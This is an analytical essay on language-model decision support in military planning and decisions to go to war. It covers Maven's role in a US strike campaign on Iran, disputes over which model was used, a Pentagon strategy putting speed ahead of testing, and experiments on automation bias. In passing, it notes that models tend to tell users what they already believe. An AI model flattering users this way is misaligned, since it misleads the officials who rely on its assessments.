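US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and about 13,000 in 38 days. Officials and analysts credit Maven with much of that pace, but they use different baselines. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven can hardly have raised the limit tenfold if US forces managed nearly half the tempo in 2003, well before it existed.

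The gain in staff time is better supported. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion, which had more than 2,000. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed a larger gain in an interview, saying that 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks to plan and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

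Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each, which is very little time to notice a mistake if the planner is the person expected to do so. Sankar was talking about planning, though, and other people may examine the targets before or afterwards. He also rejected the idea that AI picks the targets. According to analysts cited in *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* (Sunil, 2026), AI-driven targeting and a human failure to check whether target maps were up to date both played a part in the first-day strike on an Iranian girls' school.

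None of this shows that AI influenced the decision to attack Iran. Faster planning could still affect such a decision, because a leader can only choose an option that somebody has prepared. Suppose the head of government in the border example asks for a plan to destroy the neighbour's forces. If the plan takes two weeks, an ambassador has time to ask what the troops are doing and satellites can show whether they go home, whereas a plan that takes an afternoon may be ready before the ambassador has an answer. The leader can still wait, but will have to choose to do so with a finished plan available. Faster planning can also make waiting safer, since a government that knows it can respond within hours has less reason to strike early. No study has tested which effect is stronger.

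### Which model did what

Press reports named Anthropic's Claude as the language model used in the early strikes. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. CSIS also states that Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language features up to the time of writing.

Stanley stated under oath in June that a different model, Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been connected to Maven and had helped US forces fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The Justice Department's lawyers made the stronger claim that Grok had "enabled" the strikes, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*. Headlines went further and described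 Grok as firing the missiles.

Both accounts could be true, since Maven can run more than one model, but the dates are hard to reconcile. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the military used Grok only in unclassified settings. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon approved companies other than Anthropic for its most highly classified networks on 1 May, after the 38 days of strikes had ended. Perhaps Grok had earlier, limited access that nobody announced. News reports of Stanley's declaration do not say which 96 hours he meant.

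The government submitted the declaration to protect the power supply of xAI's data centres from a pollution lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. A month earlier, when Stanley was asking Congress to support Maven, he credited the platform in his written statement and did not name any model. None of these accounts separates what the language model contributed from what the computer vision, the ranking software and the staff contributed.

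Investigators studying how AI advice affected a decision to go to war will need to know which model produced it, because models differ widely in how readily they recommend escalation. The public record still does not establish which model was used in a bombing campaign with thousands of visible strikes, a sworn statement and months of press coverage. Investigators would have far less evidence if the advice were a sentence in a secret briefing.

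### The rules that set the pace

Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) on 9 January. It tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend.

Several of the strategy's orders affect integrators. Stanley's office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to meet that schedule becomes a main criterion for buying a model. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting and hiring rules. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the Pentagon's own testing rules. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth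 said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

Thirty days is a short time to install and test a model that will summarise intelligence. If four companies each released a new model every three months, one would arrive about every 23 days, and testers would have to start on the next model before the 30 days for the last one were up. They could still run a fixed set of questions automatically, including tests that compare answers with and without a deadline. But finding out how staff interpret the answers requires people and takes weeks.

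Under the strategy, officials are also to decide which AI projects to fund or drop mainly by measuring how much people use them and how they affect missions. Planners whose military exercises do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. An integrator who persuades a command not to use a language model for a particular decision would therefore lower the figures by which superiors judge the project.

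Project Grant, one of the strategy's seven priority projects, is more closely tied to peacetime decisions than anything in the Iran campaign. It is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". According to Stanley's statement, it breaks down barriers between military and intelligence data, and Indo-Pacific Command helps to lead it. Neither document explains what the software will do. If it recommends when and how hard to press a rival, officials would get its advice before any war, when a misjudged signal can start one.

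In June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which extends the push to the intelligence agencies. It calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures. The 30-day deadline for new models is in Hegseth's strategy, not in this memorandum, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to the memorandum.

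They also criticise the memorandum for naming no office to make sure that the models are reliable. This is only partly fair, because the memorandum directs the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days (by 3 October). It also asks for a plan that includes a test range for AI. However, it provides no money for either and does not specify who can stop a model that fails. Another provision would help integrators directly by requiring contracts to prevent a company from materially changing a model without the government's knowledge and approval. This would rule out major updates that the ministry discovers only when the wording of the briefings changes.

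### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use tested its own demand for quick changes. An official conceded to Axios in February that replacing Claude would be difficult because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Claude had been the first model of its kind on the classified networks, and Trump's order allowed six months to remove it.

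Replacing the model in a working system starts with installing the new one on closed networks and getting it approved, which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described as a lot of work. Then the software around it has to change. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its product. Staff who had used Claude to set up chains of automated tasks were "slow-rolling" the change, and developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built to sift large amounts of data. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or allow for Anthropic's return.

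By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved off Claude "months ago". He said the whole transition was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish it by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The six months had run out two weeks before he spoke. On 11 October Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

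Both had an interest in describing the change as smooth. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and Palantir sells its platform partly by promising that customers can switch models. "No operational impact" may well mean that nothing stopped working, but the advice could still have changed. To find out, integrators would have to run the old and new models on the same intelligence reports and compare the summaries, and neither official mentioned such a comparison.

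Michael said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Speed is easy to measure, but how much users like a model is a weaker guide to its quality, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Michael also argued that a military that depends on one supplier is stuck if that supplier falls behind, which is a good reason to have several models whatever one thinks of Anthropic. But Sankar said that users who build applications on the platform choose the models themselves. Two commands could therefore feed the same reports to different models and send the President two assessments, one more alarming than the other, with nothing to show that the difference came from the software. If officials know which model produced each assessment, they can use the disagreement as a sign that the evidence supports more than one reading.

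### Speed against testing

Defenders of fast integration can cite Stanley, who told Congress that the old way of buying software often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem, and that Maven did better because its engineers worked beside its users. Official risk assessments may also miss the harm caused by delay. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve what took four hours on government systems. That difference gives staff another reason to turn to public chatbots. Even Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of the old barriers long overdue.

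They complain that nobody built a replacement. Older military AI did one task and stayed fixed, so a single round of tests could remain valid for years, while language models do many tasks and change constantly. The number of companies cleared for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluators, facilities or legal staff. The Brennan Center, as cited by Tom's Hardware, found that Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. Despite its push for speed, the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

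Kane and Chaudhry support their case with results from HalluLens, a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These figures probably overstate the problem in Maven, because the test dates from early 2025 and asked models to answer from memory, whereas Maven analysts can give the model the documents it needs. Their more durable argument is that rushing untested systems into use may defeat the purpose, because operators who see unexplained failures stop trusting the system and work around it.

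The answer in Hegseth's strategy is to learn by using the tools. Small teams give operators a tool, collect complaints within days and send out a better version. That can work for much of what Maven does in a war. If the vision model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, somebody may notice the same day, though the people on the bus may already be dead. But it can't work for advice on starting a war, because cases are rare and errors are hard to recognise. The case for speed is therefore strongest for logistics and image analysis and weakest for the features that interpret an adversary's intent, but the 30-day rule doesn't distinguish between them.

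### NATO and China

NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven, from the same supplier as the Pentagon, for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs its military operations. It completed the purchase six months after setting out what it needed. According to Stanley's statement, the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate training and military aid for Ukraine through a shared digital workspace that hosts one of his office's data platforms.

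Unlike the United States, NATO acts by consensus, so every member government has to agree before the alliance uses force. A common picture of the enemy could make agreement easier, but a mistake in it could mislead many governments at once. Not every government will see all the information. One Maven feature uses a language model to search the rules on what the United States may share with other countries, and automatically sends approved material to partner networks. An ally asked to join a war might therefore see a display much like the American one, but with some of the reports missing.

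Much less is public about China. In 2024, researchers including some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they made by fine-tuning Meta's freely available Llama model. Reuters reported the following year that some of the army's tenders mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also releases its models openly. These are signs of interest in AI advice, but they do not establish that China has a platform like Maven. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but cites no evidence.

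Outsiders know about Maven largely from congressional hearings, lawsuits, leaked memos and Palantir's publicity, and China has few equivalent sources. Military use of an openly released model is also harder to trace than use of a purchased one, because an army can download the model without signing a contract or telling the developer. Chinese developers may therefore know even less than Anthropic did about where their models end up.

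## How leaders and their advisers use and judge AI advice

Once a government has installed a model, the model's effect depends on the people who read its output, many of whom never see the software. A head of government deciding whether to strike first relies on ministers, commanders, analysts and lawyers, who see different amounts of the system's work and have different reasons to believe or dismiss it.

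### Who uses the software and who only hears about it

A typical government would divide contact with the system roughly as follows.

| User | Usual contact with the system | What they want from it | What they often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts and staff officers | Type questions and read the answers | A usable draft before the briefing | How training shaped the model's wording |
| Lawyers | Read the assessment, sometimes query the system | Facts that fit a legal test | Whether a phrase reflects the evidence or the model's habits |
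| Senior commanders | See a shared screen, or options their staff prepared | Workable plans in time | Options that the software or the staff left out |
| Ministers | Read a summary | Support for a position they must defend | Whether another ministry's model disagrees |
| Heads of government | Read or hear a briefing | A decision they can justify | Whether AI was involved at all |

Analysts can open the reports behind a model's answer, but a head of government usually has to ask someone what the answer is based on, and that person may know little more than the leader does. A shared platform such as Maven could let leaders check the reports themselves, but only if they have time to use it.

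Lawyers must judge whether an attack is imminent and whether force is the only remaining option. An AI assessment that activity is "consistent with preparations for an attack" establishes neither, but a lawyer with ten minutes to advise may have little other evidence.

Leaders and their advisers want to act in time. A warning is of little use once an attack has begun, so a quick answer appeals even to those who doubt it.

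Leaders also want to avoid blame, which can push them either to ignore a warning or to act on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A leader might therefore feel safer ignoring a doubtful warning than starting a war because of it. But if the system keeps a log, ignoring the warning looks like a decision, and the leader could be blamed if an inquiry found that the software had predicted the attack.

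In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026), who teaches at the US Army War College, expects that leaders who followed a machine's advice into a failed war would face consequences ranging from censure to removal from office. The paper also cites several studies, among them Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, as evidence that people tend to blame machines for mistakes that humans and machines make together, which may seem to offer such leaders some protection.

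Many users prefer one option before they read any advice. A minister who favours a strike can cite a model's advice as independent support, and this is easier because models' answers tend to match the views of the person asking. If the advice is unwelcome, the minister can dismiss it as a machine's guess. Experiments cannot capture this behaviour if their participants don't care about the answer.

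Few people know how these systems work. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for a study published in 2024, and only 25 answered both of its questions about AI correctly. Among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, 33 did so in 2025. Ministers can manage without technical knowledge if they know when a system is likely to fail, such as when it interprets a regional dialect. But forecasts of war have so few past cases to draw on that even the developers may not be able to tell ministers when those forecasts are likely to be wrong.

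### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A user may act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). In the border example, the leader could start a needless war because of the model's phrase. With a different model, the leader could leave troops in barracks because the morning summary did not mention an attack.

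A system's good record can make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model has counted vehicles correctly every morning for a year. Its users have good reason to trust the count, but they may also trust its first assessment of whether a neighbouring state intends to attack, a different task on which it has no record.

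Algorithm aversion can be just as harmful. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The same person can trust AI advice too much in one case and too little in another. A minister might accept a model's forecast of an attack without question but refuse to believe its estimate of the casualties. Training that makes people more sceptical of wrong advice may therefore not help them accept correct advice.

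### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested for both failings in the 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public. The public group came from the earlier nine-country survey, run in 2022, and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or to an adversary. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way.

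Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice, and adjusted for age, sex, skill and views of AI, cadets were still less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer (8.3% compared with 18.2%).

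The results on aversion are harder to interpret. The researchers counted a round as aversion when the participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer, which happened in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But only about half the advice was correct, so cadets did not switch in close to nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets had got 77% of the practice rounds right without help, so many of those who "rejected" correct advice had probably already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

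Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether that adviser was a person or a machine. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two levels of testing. This suggests that integrators could help trained staff by stating how thoroughly they have tested a system. However, they could not honestly say that a system advising on whether to start a war had been extensively tested under similar conditions.

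Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably explains the cadets' better results, but they do not claim to have proved it. The members of the public they were compared with came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before chatbots became common. If education about AI protected the cadets, one would expect knowledge and experience of AI to predict who followed wrong advice, but they did not once the researchers accounted for the other differences. General military training, or the kind of person who chooses West Point, could explain the result equally well.

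The public's practice score was 52%, only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. A head of government judging a foreign army's intentions may be more like them than like a cadet who can see the wing. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, so it does not show how people react when a system fails to warn them.

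### Israeli personnel and decisions about strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes a larger experiment, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a realistic replica of a targeting system. Its abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

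Closing that gap is not necessarily an improvement, because more detail could make a bad recommendation more persuasive as well as help a soldier recognise a sound one. The abstract reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, which is encouraging, but experiments with civilians were less so. In a thesis at the University of Munich, Zhang found that laypeople doing simple tasks relied too much on AI when decisions were difficult and after repeated use, and that common kinds of explanation did not solve the problem. The prospect of killing civilians may have made the Israeli participants more careful. They also used the system only briefly in an experiment, while analysts in a ministry would use theirs every day.

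Reports from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli experiment. *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) quotes journalist Yuval Abraham's account of Lavender, in which officers normally spent 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Kahn and colleagues believe early reports of such hurried approvals were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a soldier who approved its targets quickly may have been following policy, whatever they thought of the software. A government could create the same problem before a war by ordering staff to include a model's assessment in every briefing unless someone objects within an hour.

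All this evidence concerns targeting. Serious consequences might also make leaders wary of a machine's advice on going to war, but the cautious choice is harder to identify there. An officer who rejects a proposed target usually forgoes one strike, whereas a leader who rejects a warning of invasion may leave the country undefended.

### Senior officers and their trust in AI

The participants in Lushenko's experiment were closer to the people who advise political leaders. In October 2023 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55, read descriptions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against a peer adversary. Each officer gave trust ratings for nine versions, which differed in features such as the technology's purpose, its accuracy and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

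| Change in the description | Average effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Highest accuracy instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial human control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

The officers did not simply defer to machines, and one wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to them, which is surprising because governments often use foreign competition to justify military AI. International regulation raised trust. So did a belief that Congress should approve the use of AI, though the evidence for this was weaker. Lushenko suggests that officers may value political approval partly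 because it shields commanders from blame.

The average trust rating for intelligence collection was 0.68, among the highest in the study. The model in the border example does intelligence work for a human reader, so these officers would probably view it more favourably than a system that carries out strikes. But a summary that helps start a war could lead to far more deaths than a single strike.

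Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the description given to officers concerned a battlefield technology in a war that had already begun. Lushenko argues that the officers' attitudes probably apply at both the tactical and strategic levels, because their job is to connect the two, and invites sceptics to repeat the study with decisions about deterrence or ending a war. Lushenko also cites a similar study of senior British officers, which found broadly consistent views across tactical and strategic uses. Neither study shows how an exhausted officer would treat a model's warning during a crisis.

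How much people say they trust an AI system may also be a poor guide to whether they use it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve technologies they do not trust. A commander might privately doubt a model and still let its summary go to the president, because using the system is official policy or because nobody has time to write another summary.

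### From cadets to heads of government

The West Point results are most relevant to junior staff who will query these systems, and Lushenko's results to commanders and their senior advisers. Heads of government differ from both groups. They are usually older than the cadets, choose many of their own advisers, have a political stake in the answer and hear from several people before they decide.

Leaders may also not know that a machine was involved. The experiments measured how participants responded to advice they knew came from AI. A leader who receives the model's phrase in a human adviser's briefing will judge the adviser rather than the model. If the adviser has accepted the phrase too readily, the leader's distrust of machines will not prompt them to question it. Labelling AI-written passages would let leaders apply that distrust, though it might also lead some to ignore a correct warning.

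Involving more people in a decision may not prevent automation bias, because researchers have found it in teams as well as individuals. Lushenko also notes that people sometimes trust AI because they see others using it, and that military leaders influence their subordinates' attitudes. If a president praises an AI system in public, a junior analyst may hesitate to say that its assessment is wrong.

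Researchers could try to recruit former ministers and national security advisers for such experiments, but there are too few for the usual methods. Suppose a study tested whether labelling AI text reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 18% to 8%, roughly the difference between the public and the cadets. If each person made one decision, the study would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. It would need fewer if each person made many decisions, but making ten decisions about war in one afternoon would feel little like making a real one.

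### Vold's case for helping commanders

People might make better decisions with AI advice than without it, even if they misuse it. Vold argues this about senior commanders, whom political leaders consult about an adversary's capabilities, the available military options and their likely consequences. Vold draws on interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, which found that they made key planning decisions using professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Intuition here means an expert's ability to see quickly which facts matter. Vold wants software to improve this ability without replacing it.

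AI could help commanders when time is short. A US Army handbook from 2023 allows a commander under severe time pressure to have staff develop only one course of action. Software could assess many more against the terrain, the weather, both sides' forces and the civilians at risk, then give the commander a ranked list. It could also draw diagrams showing how a campaign might unfold.

Vold's other proposal is a watch or ring that tracks officials' sleep and heart rate and could warn them when they are too exhausted to decide. Reporters described the president's advisers in the White House Situation Room on 12 September 2001 as having eyes "puffy from lack of sleep". Such a device monitors the officials and not the adversary, so it avoids many of the problems of AI advice. Vold recognises that it could feel like surveillance if people did not choose to wear it. Foreign intelligence services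 would also want data on a president's sleep.

Vold's own account of expertise helps explain an important limit to the argument about intuition. Good intuition is specific to a field and takes practice in a setting where people can fail safely and learn why a plan worked. Commanders can get this practice in planning operations, but hardly anyone gets it in deciding whether to start a war. Software may therefore help a general judge whether troops can reach the border in three days, but there is little expert intuition for it to sharpen when a prime minister asks whether to send them. A list of options built from military doctrine may also rank five ways of attacking and leave out the option of waiting.

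Vold claims only that such systems could have benefits, which governments would still have to weigh against serious risks, and does not endorse using them.

### Responsibility and the capacity to learn

Erskine worries that leaders may start to feel that they share responsibility with the machine, when the responsibility is still theirs. A prime minister who says "the system assessed an attack as likely" has explained where the belief came from, but has not justified acting on it.

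Erskine also expects forecasts to change how leaders interpret the rules on using force. These rules require judgements about the future, such as whether war is a last resort and whether it would do more harm than good. Suppose the model in the border example gives an 82% chance of attack. That number doesn't measure whether diplomacy could still prevent the attack, but it looks precise, and officials may begin to treat anything above 80% as permission to strike. They could weaken the rules in this way while sincerely believing they were respecting them.

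The experiments give this argument only indirect support. Officers who trust AI more when Congress or an international body has approved it may partly want someone to share the blame, as Lushenko's explanation implies. The Israeli results suggest the opposite, since participants became more reluctant to follow software as the harm to civilians increased. In the experiments described here, no researchers asked leaders how responsible they felt after taking a machine's advice on war.

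Erskine and Davis extend the concern from individual leaders to the state. They argue that governments can learn from their own conduct, and that this makes them responsive to criticism and to international rules on force. Their main example is Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its 2016 report concluded that the government had joined the war before exhausting peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how information and advice reached ministers.

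Erskine and Davis say AI could make such learning harder in several ways. New routes for information may bypass the people who used to review decisions. Investigators may find a model's output in the files but be unable to discover why the model produced it. Officials may shorten or abolish checks on the software because it seems reliable, which would build automation bias into the procedures. Models trained on past cases may steer a government towards old assumptions when it needs new ones. Erskine and Davis call the result "institutional atrophy" and present it as a risk for others to study, not something they have observed.

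One reason to doubt Erskine and Davis's argument is that governments already learn slowly from wars. The Iraq inquiry took seven years, and the errors it described happened without modern AI. Investigators might even find some parts of an AI-assisted decision easier to study. If the government had kept the model and its inputs, investigators could run the model again without a particular report and see whether the warning disappeared, which they cannot do with a minister's memory. But this would show only how the model behaved, not why people believed it. Their argument is therefore most convincing where governments keep poor records or remove human checks.

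### Renic on forecasts of success

Renic examines two questions that seem well suited to prediction software. The first is whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, which is a test in the just war tradition of thought about when war is morally acceptable. Some recent writers in that tradition also ask the second, which is whether a limited strike is likely to escalate into a full war.

Renic acknowledges that leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory, and that fear, revenge and frustration have driven many of them into reckless wars. Experts can also underestimate a country's chances, as many Russian and Western analysts did in 2022 when they expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. An AI system that had no wish for revenge and could process far more information than people can might seem a clear improvement.

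Renic doubts that a model can estimate the probability of success in a war, mainly because "success" has no fixed meaning for a model to learn from. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Each definition would give a different probability from the same facts about the armies. Morale, political will and luck also affect wars but are hard to measure, so a model may give too much weight to things it can count, such as tanks.

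In one of Renic's examples, the Vietnam War, American officials relied on statistics, including counts of enemy dead, and underestimated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. A leader could also receive an accurate forecast and still make a bad decision, because nobody had asked what would happen after a military victory. In 2011, a good forecast would have predicted that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya, but it might not have covered the political collapse that followed.

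Renic also warns of action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty tend to dive even when they would do better to stand still. Software that keeps giving a leader options could encourage the same bias, particularly if every option involves force.

These examples show that numbers can mislead leaders, but not that AI makes the problem worse. A forecast could also restrain an overconfident leader. If a president expects a quick victory and a model estimates a 20% chance of one, the president at least has to explain why the model is wrong. Renic's argument depends on how leaders use such forecasts, especially whether they treat welcome and unwelcome ones alike.

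The company Rhombus Power says its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. Raven Sentry, a system that a US special forces unit used in Afghanistan, reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with 70% accuracy, but it was used during a war, when attacks were frequent enough to provide many examples. One correct forecast of an invasion is weak evidence that a company's models are reliable unless the company also discloses how often they predicted invasions that never happened.

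### Evidence that would decide between them

Vold, Erskine, Davis and Renic could all be partly right. The same system might help a general with planning and make a prime minister overconfident. Testing their claims would require experiments that vary both the user and the question, for example by asking about troop movements and about an adversary's intentions.

Researchers could give teams of former officials the records of a real but unfamiliar crisis with the names changed. Some teams would receive AI advice, others would receive the same advice from a human analyst, and a third group would get no advice. The researchers would put errors in some of the advice. The results would support Vold's case if teams with AI considered more options and caught more mistakes. They would support Renic's if those teams became surer of victory without becoming more accurate, or if they stopped asking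 what victory meant. Researchers could test Erskine's concern by asking participants to defend their decision in public and counting how often they relied on the system's authority instead of giving reasons.

An experiment lasting a few days could not test what Erskine and Davis predict, because institutions change over years. Historians would need to compare how governments made decisions before and after they introduced AI, including how long officials deliberated, how often they overruled the system and whether anyone later corrected the procedures that had failed. Governments could start keeping these records now, including for crises in which they decide not to fight.

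## How errors grow as AI advice passes from model to leader

Most experiments on AI advice begin when someone reads it. In a ministry, several people have already handled the advice by then, and a small early mistake may have become a large one. Developers, integrators and users each have only some of the information needed to catch the mistake.

| Group | Wants | Knows | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
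| Developers | Sales, a good reputation and answers that customers like | How they trained the model and how it did in tests | What staff ask it, and what a leader does with the answer |
| Integrators | A system that works on time and that people use | Which data they connected, when a warning appears and who receives it | Why the model chose a phrase, and what the leader took it to mean |
| Users | A quick, clear answer they can defend | The political situation and what other advisers think | Which data and settings lie behind a warning, and how often such warnings are false |

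In the border example, judging the warning requires knowing both the neighbour's history and how often the model raises false alarms. The head of government knows only the history, and the developer, who may know the false-alarm rate, has never heard of the border.

### How a caveat disappears

Suppose the model writes that the troop movements are "consistent with preparations for an attack, but also with an exercise", and adds that it has no recent data on ammunition. The briefing form has room for one sentence, so the analyst keeps only "consistent with preparations for an attack". A commander tells the defence minister that the evidence points to an attack. The minister tells the head of government that the intelligence services expect an attack.

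Each person in this chain shortened the message for a busier reader without lying, but each version sounded more certain than the last. The missing line about ammunition may have mattered most, because an army that intends to invade needs far more of it than an army on exercise. The head of government could ask for the original text but has no reason to, since the final version contains no sign of a caveat. Integrators could make this less likely by adding a box to the form for information the model lacked.

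Investigators found that before the American airstrike on the Iranian girls' school, the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and that some of its systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Air Force Times cited people briefed on early findings, who said Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by another agency. By late November the Pentagon had not published the results of its inquiry.

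The school strike was a targeting failure, so it applies to the decision to fight only by analogy. AI may not have caused it. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Organisations lost track of each other's notes long before AI, but software that assembles a briefing from many databases can make a gap harder to notice because the finished briefing looks complete.

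### Shared sources and missing checks

Leaders tend to trust a warning more when two agencies give it. But if the intelligence service and the foreign ministry both warn of an attack, the leader may not know that both used the same model, or that they used different models to summarise the same intercepted message. Intelligence agencies have long struggled with this problem, which they call circular reporting. When staff copied a sentence from one report into another, an attentive reader could recognise it. Language models make the repetition harder to spot because they reword what they summarise, so two AI summaries of one message may share almost no phrases.

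Each group can also assume that another has checked for errors. The developer tests the model in general and expects the customer to test it on local data. The integrator takes the developer's results as proof that the model works, and mainly tests whether it runs on the ministry's network. The analyst assumes that nobody would have approved an unreliable system. The head of government assumes that the analyst has read the original reports.

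Several half-hearted checks can be worse than one careful one. Suppose three people would each catch 80% of errors if they thought nobody else was checking. If they all worked that carefully and missed errors independently, together they would let through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If each relaxes because of the other two and catches only 40%, they would let through 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which is more than the 20% that one careful person would let through alone.

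There is some evidence that language models make people relax in this way, a form of automation bias. Researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found that people who use these models spend less and less time scrutinising the results, according to Defense One (2026). Users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the risk depends more on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than on whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis was talking about military operations, which forces repeat often enough to learn from, but a later check is much less useful to a leader who has just started a war by mistake.

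### A worked example with fictional numbers

An example with fictional numbers shows how much these mistakes can change a leader's estimate. Suppose 1% of a neighbour's troop movements are preparations for an attack. A warning system flags 90% of those preparations, but also 5% of the harmless movements.

Out of 40,000 such cases, 400 would be real attacks, and the system would flag 360 of them. It would also flag 1,980 of the 39,600 harmless cases. Only 360 of the 2,340 flagged cases would be real, so a flagged case has about a 15% chance of being an attack.

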